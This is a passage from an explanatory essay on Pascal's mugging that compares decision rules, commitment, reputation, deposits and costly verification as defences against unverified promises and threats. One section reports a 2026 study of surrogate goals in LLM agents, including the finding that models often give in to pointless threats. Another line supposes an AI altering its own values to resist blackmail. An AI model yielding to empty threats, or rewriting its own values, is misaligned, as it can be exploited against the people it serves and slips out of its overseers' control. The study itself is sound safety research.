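Tarsney answers that the final result also depends on things the target doesn't control. For instance, an investor who cares about total savings at retirement is also unsure what their other assets will be worth. When this background uncertainty is wide enough, a good gamble can dominate a safe choice it otherwise wouldn't. The gamble's small loss hardly raises the chance of falling below any particular total, and its possible gain can lower that chance by more. Dominance is harder to achieve when the gamble's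 advantage depends on a tiny probability.

A short calculation shows how this applies to the mugging. Let F(x) be the probability that the background is worth x or less. If the target refuses, this is also the probability that the total is x or less. If it pays, that probability is at least (1 − p) × F(x + d), because with probability 1 − p it simply loses the price. Paying can dominate only if

(1 − p) × F(x + d) ≤ F(x) for every x

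Suppose the lower tail of the background distribution shrinks exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for every b units. The condition is then very nearly p × b ≥ d.

The promised reward no longer affects the decision, so a claimant cannot make the target pay by promising more. The claimant can still succeed by lowering the price to p × b, much as a claimant facing a ceiling can lower it to p × M.

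The rule protects selfish targets better than generous ones. Bostrom's Pascal has to pay only if his uncertainty about the background value is on a scale of at least about 10¹⁶ days. If he cares only about his own life, his uncertainty is well below that, and he may keep his wallet. But Tarsney's argument is mainly about people who care about the total value in the world. Ten quadrillion future lives of 20,000 days each would come to 2 × 10²⁰ days. Someone whose uncertainty about the world's total is on that scale would have to pay Bostrom's mugger, if the distribution has exponential tails on both sides.

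Even where the rule permits the target to refuse, it does not require refusal, so how often a claimant can collect depends on what else guides the target's choice. The rule never makes the target turn down a good long shot, though it may give no reason to take one.

### Treating an estimate as evidence

A target can also allow for mistakes in its own estimates. Holden Karnofsky recommended this in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, a 2011 post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that an estimate of an action's value is only evidence, which people should combine with what they already know about how much good actions usually do.

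In Karnofsky's example, the value of an action has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a particular action is worth X, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of e. By Bayes' rule, the adjusted value is

X / (1 + e²)

The estimate of a mugger's offer is so rough that the true value could easily be zero. Karnofsky represents this by setting the error e equal to the estimate X, which makes the adjusted value X/(1 + X²). This value is highest at 0.5, for a promise of 1, and falls as the promise grows, so a promise of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a promise of 10¹⁸ about 10⁻¹⁸.

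Karnofsky also argued that if donors took estimates literally, charities would do best to advertise programmes with high estimated value and withhold details that might lower the estimates. Under his adjustment, a charity gains by giving donors information that makes its estimate more reliable.

A mugger who knows the rule can still succeed by promising less. If the mugger asks for 0.1, the agent will accept any promise between about 0.1 and 9.9. A mugger can also try to make a huge promise look precise, for example by forging records, because the adjusted value rises with X if e stays fixed.

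The protection against vast promises comes mostly from using a normal distribution as the prior for an action's value. Under this prior, the probability that an action is worth 10 or more is about 10⁻²³, and the probability of larger values falls extremely fast. A target with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that a magician can deliver any amount doesn't have a normal prior, and would need a reason to adopt one.

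Using this distribution can also lead the target to reject real opportunities. Suppose careful research finds that a project is worth 1,000, with an error of only 100 either way. The adjusted value is 1,000/10,001, or about 0.1. This is lower than the adjusted value of a project estimated at 1 with an error of 1, so the target would pass up what is probably an excellent project.

### Should Pascal trust the shadiest mugger?

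Russell's dialogue applies a similar idea to probabilities, when Pascal allows for misjudging how trustworthy tomorrow's mugger is. In the simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, and the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, and his guess is no better than a coin toss. Whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger hears the guess and promises enough to make the wallet, worth 1, look like a purchase worth 1.5:

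| Pascal's guess | Days promised | Value by his guess | Value at the average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 7,500 |

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. This is because his guess about their honesty carries no information, but the mugger who seems less honest promises 10,000 times as much to make up for seeming that way. A claimant who knows the plan should try to seem as dishonest as possible.

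Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stay with the average. Arnauld agrees for the simple model, but says that real impressions carry some information and that Pascal could misjudge how much.

So Russell gives a second model, in which both the true chances and Pascal's errors follow normal distributions on a logarithmic scale. The true chance is centred on 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of two powers of ten. Pascal's estimate is centred on the true chance, with a standard deviation of three. The correction factors printed in the dialogue do not follow from these numbers. They fit a distribution centred on 10⁻²⁰:

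| Pascal's estimate | Printed correction | Recomputed, centred on 10⁻¹⁶ | Recomputed, centred on 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | divide by about 5,000 | divide by about 9 | divide by about 5,400 |
| 10⁻¹² | divide by 225 | multiply by about 2.6 | divide by about 224 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | multiply by about 1,500 | multiply by about 900,000 | multiply by about 1,500 |

The correction combines two effects. Because Pascal's estimates are unreliable, he should move the estimate of 10⁻¹² towards what he expected beforehand, which lowers it to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. But he is still unsure of the true chance by a factor of almost 50 either way, and the higher possibilities dominate an average. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Averaging over his remaining uncertainty multiplies the lowered estimate by about 1,500, to 2.6 × 10⁻¹².

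The difference changes the advice. Arnauld says that a Pascal who estimates 10⁻¹² should resist an offer whose expected value, on that estimate, is 100 wallets. Under the distribution as stated, the offer's expected value is about 260 wallets, so he should take it. The odd preference for shady muggers also becomes much stronger, because Pascal should multiply an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by 900,000.

In either case, Arnauld admits, the correction is always finite, so a large enough promise still gets around it.

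The lesson is more useful for choices without a mugger. Arnauld imagines donors choosing between well-understood bed nets and a speculative project that might help far more people. If the donors tend to overestimate very small probabilities, they should discount the project, perhaps heavily, though they will then sometimes discount a project that deserved the money.

### The case for taking long shots

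Many of these remedies make the target turn down some gambles that seem worth taking. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who refuses long shots on principle must reject an obvious improvement in some cases.

In their example, a raffle gives a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer modifies the machine to save 10,000, but 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. This is surely an improvement. Each further modification multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 modifications, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and a malfunction saves nobody. If every step was an improvement, the final machine is better than the original, so a large enough gain can make up for a small drop in probability. Repeating such drops can make the probability as small as one likes.

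In another version of the story, a dying person has a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to trade it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but someone who makes 50,000 of them has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night. A person whose utility rises steadily to a ceiling at a million years would stop after six trades, with a 99.4% chance of living that long. Stopping there seems sensible, but the same person would also refuse a billion years if it meant 0.1% more risk.

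Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) also defends long shots. One of its arguments is that people who reject them may have to let their choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, even when those events and their choices could not affect each other.

Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, someone who accepts every long shot must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. A claimant could then promise an infinite reward instead of using arrow notation to write a huge finite one.

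Kosonen opens the thesis with a dialogue about a similar target. Satan offers to toss a coin every fifty years. Tails means fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth, and heads means an enormous number of happy planets. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly never land heads. Pascal accepts, and so do the inhabitants of every other planet Satan visits.

A target can find that argument convincing and still distrust a mugger, because nobody chose the raffle machine's numbers to get paid. But the target would need something like Hanson's leverage penalty to refuse every mugger without using a ceiling or a threshold.

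## Does deciding in advance to refuse solve the problem?

In the entry model, the target decides about each offer after hearing it, and imitators keep arriving until the target's expected gain is zero. The target might do better by committing to a rule before any offer arrives. If claimants know the rule, it affects who turns up as well as who collects.

### Choosing an act and choosing a rule

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the difference with a blackmailer who releases a computer virus and demands money, but only when the blackmailer predicts that the victim will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the victim less than refusing, so causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause from that point on, recommends paying. Yet the same theory recommends building agents that refuse, because the blackmailer never releases the virus against them.

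An updateless agent avoids this mismatch. Before taking account of what it has observed, it chooses a policy, and then it acts on that policy. A policy is a plan for every situation the agent might meet. Wei Dai proposed the best-known version, updateless decision theory, in 2009. The name is slightly misleading, because the agent still learns and can act on what it learns. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky describes learning as reacting to new information the way one's past self would have wanted.

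*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) applies closely related reasoning to a blackmailer who makes occasional mistakes. With probability 0.0009, the blackmailer wrongly predicts that an agent will pay. Suppose the price is $1,000 and the threatened damage is $1,000,000. An agent with a policy of paying attracts the blackmailer every time and loses $1,000. An agent with a policy of refusing loses, on average,

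0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900

so refusing is slightly better. Fiona, the agent in the paper's example, refuses even with the blackmail letter in her hand, when she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly and that refusing will now cost her far more than paying. Many people find this hard to accept, as the paper anticipates. But an agent that pays whenever a letter arrives does not have a policy of refusing, and a good predictor would know it.

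The advice to refuse depends on how often the blackmailer is wrong. If it were 0.2% of the time, refusing would cost $2,000 on average, and by the same reasoning it would be better to pay.

### Why promises are harder than threats

A threatener who knows that the target always refuses has nothing to gain by making a threat, and may lose more by carrying it out. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an advanced AI might even change its values to resist blackmail better.

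The same paper points out that blackmail is hard to define. A barista also withholds a latte unless the customer pays $3.95, and a customer with a policy of ignoring such demands would go without coffee. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, another LessWrong post, suggests that a declared intention is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the speaker worse off than never having declared it. A bank that warns it will repossess a house after missed payments is protecting its own interests, so a borrower who ignores the warning will probably lose the house. This test is useful, but it doesn't count the five-dollar demand from Yudkowsky's stranger as a threat if the stranger loses nothing by killing simulated people. In that case, a known refusal gives the stranger no reason to hold back.

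When the offers are promises, a known policy of refusing still removes the imitators' motive. But the truthful claimants in the entry model make their offers whatever the target does, and Pascal's choice to pay or refuse doesn't affect whether a magician has magic. At a price of 5 and a reward of 1,000, the target gives up 995 each time it refuses a truthful claimant.

A target that commits to refusing everyone is no worse off, because without a commitment the imitators already reduce its expected gain to zero. Truthful claimants are worse off, because each used to collect 1 on average and now collects nothing. The main objection to blanket refusal is that a different commitment could do better.

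In some deals, an agent gets the reward because it has a policy of paying. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) discusses a driver who gives an agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 after predicting that the agent will later pay $1,000. The driver is fallible and helps a refuser 30% of the time, so refusing has an expected value of −$700,000 if a missed benefit counts as a $1,000,000 loss. The driver delivers first, relying on the agent's policy, whereas in an unverified offer the target pays first and the claimant doesn't need to predict anything.

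A commitment to refuse can also include exceptions. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* discusses the mugger who tears open the sky after the target first declines. The writer would refuse at first, because paying would let other people exploit everyone who reasons the same way, but would pay once the sky opened, because the mugger could no longer gain by lying. This policy rejects imitators but still accepts an offer from a magician who is willing to give a demonstration.

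### When does refusing early claimants deter later ones?

A mugger cannot inspect Pascal's decision rule but may have heard how Pascal treated the last mugger. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* observes that modelling an agent's rule is in many ways like judging the agent by its reputation. Economists have studied this kind of reputation using a story about a chain store.

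The economist Reinhard Selten set out the puzzle in 1978. A monopolist faces a series of possible competitors, one after another. Each competitor decides whether to enter the market, and the monopolist then either gives way or fights with ruinous prices. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give the payoffs for one round as follows, where a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1:

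| What happens | Competitor gains | Monopolist gains |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | a |
| Competitor enters, monopolist gives way | b | 0 |
| Competitor enters, monopolist fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs and the number of rounds, the monopolist can't frighten off later competitors by fighting the first few. In the last round there is nobody left to frighten, so the monopolist gives way. Fighting in the second-to-last round can't change that, so the monopolist gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so every competitor enters.

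Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by having the competitors give a small probability to the monopolist being tough, meaning that it gains from fighting. An ordinary monopolist then has a reason to behave like a tough one, because giving way even once would prove that it isn't tough. A competitor stays out if the probability it gives to the monopolist being tough is above bⁿ, where n is the number of rounds left, including its own. If b is 1/2, a probability of one in a thousand keeps competitors out while more than ten rounds remain.

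The deterrent fades towards the end. If the credence is one in ten, competitors stay out until three rounds remain. At that point an ordinary monopolist would fight a third of the time, so the competitor expects a fight with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4

and enters. If the monopolist does fight, the next competitor's credence that it is tough rises to 0.1/0.4, or 25%, which leaves that competitor indifferent between entering and staying out.

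A reputation for refusing can similarly protect a target from threats. A claimant who spends 1 to approach and demands 5 gains 4 if the target pays and loses 1 if it refuses. Dividing by 5 to match the table gives b = 0.8. Suppose the threatened damage is 9, so refusing leaves the target 4 worse off than paying. If claimants think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the target enjoys refusing, they stay away as long as at least 31 rounds remain. If an approach costs only 0.001, b rises to 0.9998, and the same reputation deters claimants only while at least about 34,500 rounds remain. A reputation therefore gives less protection against people who send millions of messages, unless the target expects to hear from very many of them.

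A target also loses more by building a reputation for refusing when threats are large. If the threatened damage is 1,000 and the demand is 5, refusing a genuine threat loses the target 995 more than paying would, and each claimant the refusal deters saves it 5. The target has to deter at least 199 claimants to break even. If it values each encounter at less than 99.5% of the one before, even an endless series of deterred claimants could not make up for the loss. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a monopolist that discounts the future this heavily gives way to the first competitor.

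The analogy is even weaker for promises, because the monopolist profits whenever a competitor stays away, while the target earns nothing when an imitator does. To keep its reputation, the target must also turn down truthful claimants, so it protects its savings but collects none of the rewards they offer.

### Paying slightly less than one time in five

A target can discourage imitators without refusing everyone. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* explains how, using a strategy from Yudkowsky's fiction. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose both regard $5 each as fair, but the first player offers only $4. The second player should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than

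$6 × 5/6 = $5

and would have done better by offering an even split. The second player still gets $4 about 83% of the time. An offer of $1 calls for a probability slightly below 5/9, so even a very greedy proposal succeeds more than half the time without being profitable.

The same method works in the entry model, where an approach costs 1 and imitators break even if the target pays 20% of the time. If the target commits to paying slightly less often than that, they stay away. The offers that remain are all truthful, and the target gains about

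0.2 × (1,000 − 5) = 199

from each one.

| Target's rule | Imitators per truthful claimant | Target's gain per truthful claimant | Truthful claimant's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides after each offer | 199 | 0 | 1 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays just under 20% of the time | 0 | about 199 | about 1 |

A target that hasn't committed pays at almost exactly the same rate as one that has, but it gains nothing, because it would go back to paying everyone as soon as the imitators left. A committed target turns down four out of five offers it knows are genuine.

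If truthful claimants would accept less than 5, the target could do better by paying everyone slightly less than 1. Imitators would still lose money, and the target would gain about 999 from every truthful claimant instead of 199. But the target would need to control the price, which the claimant usually sets.

Randomising works less well when approaching the target costs little. At a cost of 0.001, the target's gain per truthful offer falls to about 0.2, and as the cost nears zero, the rule approaches outright refusal. An agent that anyone can contact for free should therefore refuse unverified offers unless it has another way to tell truthful claimants from imitators.

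The target must also decide only once per approach. If an imitator who has already paid the cost of 1 can ask ten times, and the target chooses afresh each time, the chance of collecting at least once is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

Haggling causes the same problem in the $10 game. A commenter on the LessWrong post worries about someone who opens with a greedy offer and improves it after each rejection. Even a player who insists on a fair second offer can be exploited this way. The proposer can ask for $9, succeed about half the time, and offer an even split when that fails, for an average of about $7. A firm rule against second offers would prevent this, but it would also block honest people who come back with new information.

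### Redirecting a threat towards something harmless

A target that sometimes refuses threats will sometimes suffer the threatened harm. Surrogate goals are meant to reduce that harm. A user gives an AI agent an additional goal that the user doesn't care about, so that threats against the agent can target that goal instead of something the user values.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with an example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking her rival Bob's business unless his AI agent withdraws from the local market. Bob can instruct the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice then has an equally good chance of success if she threatens to burn the money instead, and if the agent refuses and she carries out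 that threat, Bob loses nothing.

The substitute threat must require the same resources from Alice as the original, and she must believe that the agent cares about both equally. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the substitute. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original kind of threat, but this might hurt him if she ignores the surrogate goal. Unlike a policy of refusing, this arrangement leaves Alice no worse off, so she has no reason to resist it.

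In experiments published in April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could respond to substitute threats just as they would to ordinary ones. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a substitute. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours, and the substitute is to burn the money that spreading them would have cost.

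The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and instructs the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples, so that it gives in to a substitute threat as often as to the matching ordinary threat.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether the scenario contains a substitute threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model does not know during the last step that the original threat was harmless.
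- A variant of the three-step procedure uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the responses best, with the three-step procedure close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. The team also used 1,216 scenarios to check whether the agents had started to prevent money from burning when nobody was making a threat. In these scenarios, the three-step procedure changed behaviour by roughly 1% to 5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when it did not.

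The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when the paper came out, so newer models may follow the simple prompt better. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, and the three-step procedure produced usable responses from it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The experiments showed that an agent can treat the two kinds of threat alike, but they did not include a real Alice, so they did not show that threateners would notice and switch.

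An incidental finding is more worrying for a target surrounded by imitators. In preliminary tests, even strong models were often as likely to give in to a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to an ordinary one. Other models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat. The team had to add instructions against both tendencies before it could test surrogate goals.

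Surrogate goals would do little about Pascal's mugging. They redirect threats so that carrying one out does less harm, but an imitator who is bluffing can't carry out the threat anyway and still collects just as often. If the imitator makes a false promise instead, the target loses only what it hands over, and redirecting threats cannot recover that.

### Claimants who cannot be deterred

A commitment to refuse has no effect on claimants who don't consider how the target will respond. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the example of a boulder rolling towards a car. The driver should swerve, since swerving doesn't make future boulders more likely. But this gives threateners a reason to behave as much like a boulder as possible. Another commenter thinks companies already do this by giving the customer-service staff who turn people away no power to negotiate.

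The reply in the thread is that a boulder someone has pushed is still a threat, so the driver should not swerve. This is reasonable if the driver can see who pushed it, but with the stranger in Balfour's pub, Pascal would have to know whether the story is true to know which rule applies. If the stranger invented the plague to get a pint, refusing is the right policy. If the plague is real, it is like a natural boulder, because refusing to buy drinks does not deter plagues.

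Threateners can make commitments too. One comment in the thread calls the two sides' positions symmetrical, since the target wants to be someone who refuses whatever the threatener does, and the threatener wants to be someone who carries out threats whatever the target does. If both succeed, the target suffers the harm and the threatener also loses by inflicting it. Kreps and Wilson found a similar contest in a model where a monopolist and a single repeated competitor each suspect that the other might be tough. Each side keeps fighting at a loss, with a small chance of giving up in each round, in the hope that the other will give up first.

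People who run a swindle on thousands of targets are unlikely to commit to carrying out their threats, since doing so against everyone who refuses would take a lot of resources. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats arise, carrying out threats probably damages most threateners' reputations, but there are exceptions such as the mafia, whose members may gain respect from it.

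Claimants also have to know the target's rule and believe it. *Chain Store Paradoxon* revises Kreps and Wilson's model so that the monopolist has a small chance of being able to commit itself, but competitors may misread the commitment. Committing then becomes useless, the reputation effect breaks down and Selten's original result returns. This is a result about one model, but it suggests that a commitment may fail when other people can see it only imperfectly.

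Randomised payment is particularly vulnerable to imitators who have not heard of the rule. Suppose 999 of them arrive for each truthful claimant. By paying 20% of all these offers, the target loses an average of

0.2 × (1,000 × 5 − 1,000) = 800

for each truthful claimant. A target that refused everyone would lose nothing, so refusal is safer until the rule is well known.

### When the best plan is still to pay

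Even a perfectly visible commitment does not settle which rule to commit to. An updateless agent that maximises expected utility still multiplies chances by stakes, only earlier. Let e be the probability that someone will carry out a real threat against a target known to refuse, and let H be the harm. If the alternative is a policy that costs d in payments, refusing is better only when

e × H < d

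Fiona passes this test because her blackmailer rarely makes mistakes and the damage is limited, but Pascal may not. Suppose a mugger threatens to destroy 10¹⁸ happy days unless Pascal hands over a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal has a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that the mugger can and will do it, and thinks that one such magician in fifty would ignore Pascal's reputation for refusing. Then e is 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, refusing loses two happy days on average, and paying is the better plan. A policy of paying would attract imitators, which raises its cost. But if they raised it to 1,000 wallets, the mugger could make the threat 1,000 times larger, and paying would still be better.

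With promises, the best plan depends on what the target can afford. Suppose one truthful claimant among eight billion people offers 10¹⁸ happy days at a price of 5, and everyone else will copy the offer if it pays. A target with 1,000 to spend can pay only 200 of them, so its chance of paying the truthful one is 1 in 40 million. If it instead commits to paying just under 20% of the time, the imitators won't make the offer, and the target's chance of getting the reward rises to almost one in five. Even a target that cares only about expected utility should make that commitment.

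The best plan for a target with 40 billion to spend is to pay all eight billion claimants, which makes the reward certain. A commitment that reduced its chance of the reward to 20% would save less than 40 billion but lower its expected gain by about 8 × 10¹⁷ happy days. For much the same reason, Russell's Pascal is planning correctly by his own standards when he resolves today to accept the mugger's offer tomorrow.

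In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the post's author tells Yudkowsky that letting one's actions depend on new information helps in some situations and invites exploitation in others, and that no rule can distinguish the two without relying on prior beliefs. Agents with different priors will therefore choose different policies, and some of those policies will clash.

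A floor on utility makes refusing in advance much easier to justify. If no harm can count for more than 1,000,000 and the price is 5, refusing is the better policy as long as e is below one in 200,000. A threatener could change that only by convincing the target that real threats against known refusers are more common than the target thinks.

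## Can claimants be made to prove or stake something?

A target that commits to refusing everyone keeps imitators away, but it also turns down claimants who would have delivered. It could instead choose rules that honest claimants would accept but imitators would not. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, studies how to choose rules that lead to good outcomes when people act in their own interest.

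*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) uses a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays their own bid to illustrate the problem. Someone who values the item at $100 may bid only $70, hoping for a bargain, and lose it to someone who values it at $90 and bids $80. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them, because a lower bid could lose them the auction but could not reduce the price they pay.

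The target needs a rule under which an imitator does better by making no offer. Economists call such a rule incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is in each participant's interest.

### Deposits

The target could pay only claimants who put up a deposit, which they lose if they break the promise. Suppose an imitator collects the price, d, delivers nothing, and has a chance e of losing a deposit of size D. The imitator's average gain is

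d − e × D

which is negative when D is greater than d/e. If the price is 5 and the chance of enforcement is 25%, any deposit above 20 makes copying the offer a losing business. In the entry model, where an approach costs 1, a deposit above 16 is already enough.

As with a costly signal, the size of the promised reward makes no difference, because the imitator collects only the price.

If the target receives the lost deposits, the target is also safe from imitators who have not heard of the rule and from people who sincerely believe they have magic. Each takes 5 and, with a deposit of 20, gives back 5 on average. But a target that profits from broken promises has a reason to say a promise was broken even when it was kept, so someone neutral should hold the deposit and judge the result.

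That judge will sometimes be wrong. If an honest claimant has a chance w of losing the deposit by mistake, a deposit of 20 costs them 20 × w on average, and they will stay away once w reaches 25%. The judge must therefore be more likely to take a liar's deposit than an honest claimant's. This is Spence's condition for a useful signal, applied to a deposit instead of a diploma.

Waiting also costs the claimant money. At 5% interest, a deposit of 20 returned in ten years without interest is worth about 12.30 today, so the claimant loses 7.70 to earn a price of 5. The holder can solve this by paying interest. Nobody can solve it for a reward promised a thousand years from now, because no imitator expects to face a judge then, so e is zero and no deposit is large enough.

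Some honest claimants also have no money. Suppose four of the ten truthful claimants in the entry model can't raise the deposit, and the others can do so at negligible cost:

| Target's rule | Target's gain from the ten truthful claimants |
|---|---|
| Decides after each offer | 0 |
| Pays everyone just under 20% of the time | about 1,990 |
| Pays only those with a deposit | 5,970 |
| Pays those with a deposit, and others just under 20% of the time | about 6,766 |

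The last rule is the best of the four. An imitator without a deposit still expects to collect slightly less than the approach costs. A claimant who can afford the deposit collects 5 by posting it, but only about 1 by claiming to be unable to afford it.

A target with unbounded utility will struggle to keep either deposit rule. Bostrom's mugger could explain that people from the Seventh Dimension carry no livres. Pascal still values the promise at 100 happy days, so he will want to make an exception, and every imitator can then give the same explanation. Requiring a deposit therefore takes the same kind of commitment as refusing to pay. It also has the same weakness, because a target that could afford to pay everyone may calculate that it should.

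### Payment on delivery

A simpler rule is to pay only after the reward arrives. Imitators then collect nothing, and the target doesn't need a judge to punish them. When the reward is money, the claimant can deduct the price from it. Bostrom's mugger first offered to return double the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet. He could have let Pascal keep the wallet and brought him 10 livres the next day, and both men would have ended up with the same amount as under the original deal.

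Payment on delivery moves the risk to the claimant. Once the target has received 1,000, it gains 5 by not paying, and an honest claimant who foresees this will not deliver. The two sides can solve this by having a neutral party hold the payment until the reward arrives. A claimant can also deliver in instalments. For example, a magician who offers Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days for his wallet could give him the first thousand before asking for it.

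The rule fails when the claimant needs the money to produce the reward. In Balfour's pub, the price of the pint is supposed to keep the vaccine plant running, so a drink bought after the rescue would be too late. The rule also works badly for threats and warnings, because the promised result is that nothing happens. If no plague comes, Pascal can't tell whether the pint prevented it or the stranger made it up.

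### How often should the target check?

The participant in the 2010 exchange who recommended investigating before paying did not say how often to investigate. An offer the target can pay to check is no longer strictly unverified, but checking every claimant may cost more than it saves.

Suppose a check always exposes an imitator, who then receives nothing and pays a fine, F. If the target checks a share a of all offers, an imitator's average gain is

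(1 − a) × d − a × F

which is negative when a is greater than d/(d + F). With a price of 5 and a fine of 20, the target must check more than

5 / (5 + 20) = 20%

of offers. The matching figure for a deposit of 20 was 25%, because there the imitator kept the price even when caught. Without a fine, the target would have to check every offer, or 80% of them if each approach costs the imitator 1.

If each check costs the target 100, checking a fifth of offers costs an average of 20 per offer and leaves a gain of 975 from each truthful claimant. Paying at random just under 20% of the time gains only 199. Checking is better until each check costs nearly 4,000.

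When the policy works, imitators stay away, so every check finds an honest claimant. The checks then seem like a waste of money, and the target will be tempted to stop them. If it does and imitators find out, they will come back.

A larger fine allows fewer checks. With a fine of 4,995, one check per thousand offers would be enough. But the target can't collect 4,995 from a stranger who has left the alley, so in practice the fine can't exceed the stranger's deposit.

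Economists have studied costly checks since Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), which asked why firms borrow through bonds that pay a fixed sum. Only the firm's owner knows how much a project has earned, unless someone pays for an audit. Without an audit, the repayment can't depend on the earnings, because the owner would report whichever figure led to the smallest repayment. The firm therefore owes a fixed amount, say 100, and isn't audited if it pays. If the owner reports that the project did badly, the firm is audited and repays less. Townsend interprets this audit as bankruptcy.

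An audit checks the kind of report a liar would make. Borrowers lie to pay less, so lenders should check reports of bad news. For the same reason, the target of an offer should check large promises, since claimants lie to get paid.

Townsend also found that auditing bad reports only some of the time can make one side better off without hurting the other, and gave bank inspections and tax audits as examples of random checking. If the borrower's utility has no lower bound, the chance of an audit can be almost zero as long as the penalty is severe enough. The lender is then using the mugger's method of influencing someone with a tiny chance of an enormous loss. A borrower who followed Monton in treating small probabilities as zero would ignore this threat and cheat.

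### Choosing whom to check

Often several people want the same money. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies how to choose among applicants when the giver has one prize, cannot charge for it, and can check any applicant's claims at a cost. The best method is a "favoured-agent mechanism", in which one applicant gets the prize by default, without a check. If another applicant makes a strong enough claim, the giver checks whoever claims most and hands over the prize if the claim is true.

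For example, suppose a foundation has one grant and two applicants, Ada and Carl. Each project is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, only its applicant knows the value, and a check costs 8. If Ada is the favoured applicant, then by the article's formula the foundation should give her the grant unless Carl claims at least 40.

At exactly 40, the foundation is indifferent. Giving Ada the grant unchecked is worth 50 on average. Asking her too and checking the higher claim brings a project worth 58 on average, and subtracting 8 for the check also leaves 50.

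Neither applicant gains by lying. Carl can win only after a check, which would expose a lie. If Carl claims less than 40, Ada gets the grant whatever she says. Otherwise, she also needs a check to win. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) also shows that lying never helps under this mechanism. In the example, the mechanism brings the foundation 60.8 on average, compared with about 58.7 from always checking the higher claim and 50 from choosing at random.

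Ben-Porath and colleagues extend the method to a giver who would sometimes prefer to keep the prize. If that preference is strong enough, the giver keeps it by default. A target would then keep its money unless someone promises more than the price plus the cost of a check, in which case it would check the largest promise. Ben-Porath and colleagues also allow for fines, and find that the giver can carry out each check with probability 1/(1 + fine), where the fine is measured in multiples of the prize. With a prize of 5 and a fine of 20, the fine is four times the prize, so the probability is again 20%.

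To apply the model to Bostrom's Pascal, assume that impostors don't bother to claim magic because they can't pass a check. Pascal then has to check only in the one case in 10¹⁶ where a real magician turns up, and in every other case he keeps a wallet worth one happy day. Checking is therefore better than paying blindly as long as a check costs less than about 10¹⁶ happy days. But if no check is possible, Pascal should hand over the wallet under the model, because the promise is worth an expected 100 happy days, so costly verification protects an agent with unbounded utility only from promises that someone could verify.

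In the model, an applicant who is harder to check is more likely to become the favoured one. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this gives applicants an incentive to make themselves harder to check, for example by claiming that the evidence is in the Seventh Dimension. Applicants whom the giver cannot easily fine are also more likely to be favoured.

Some tests are also too dangerous to run. If a mad scientist threatens to destroy the Earth with a black hole, we can't safely test the threat by waiting to see whether the black hole appears.

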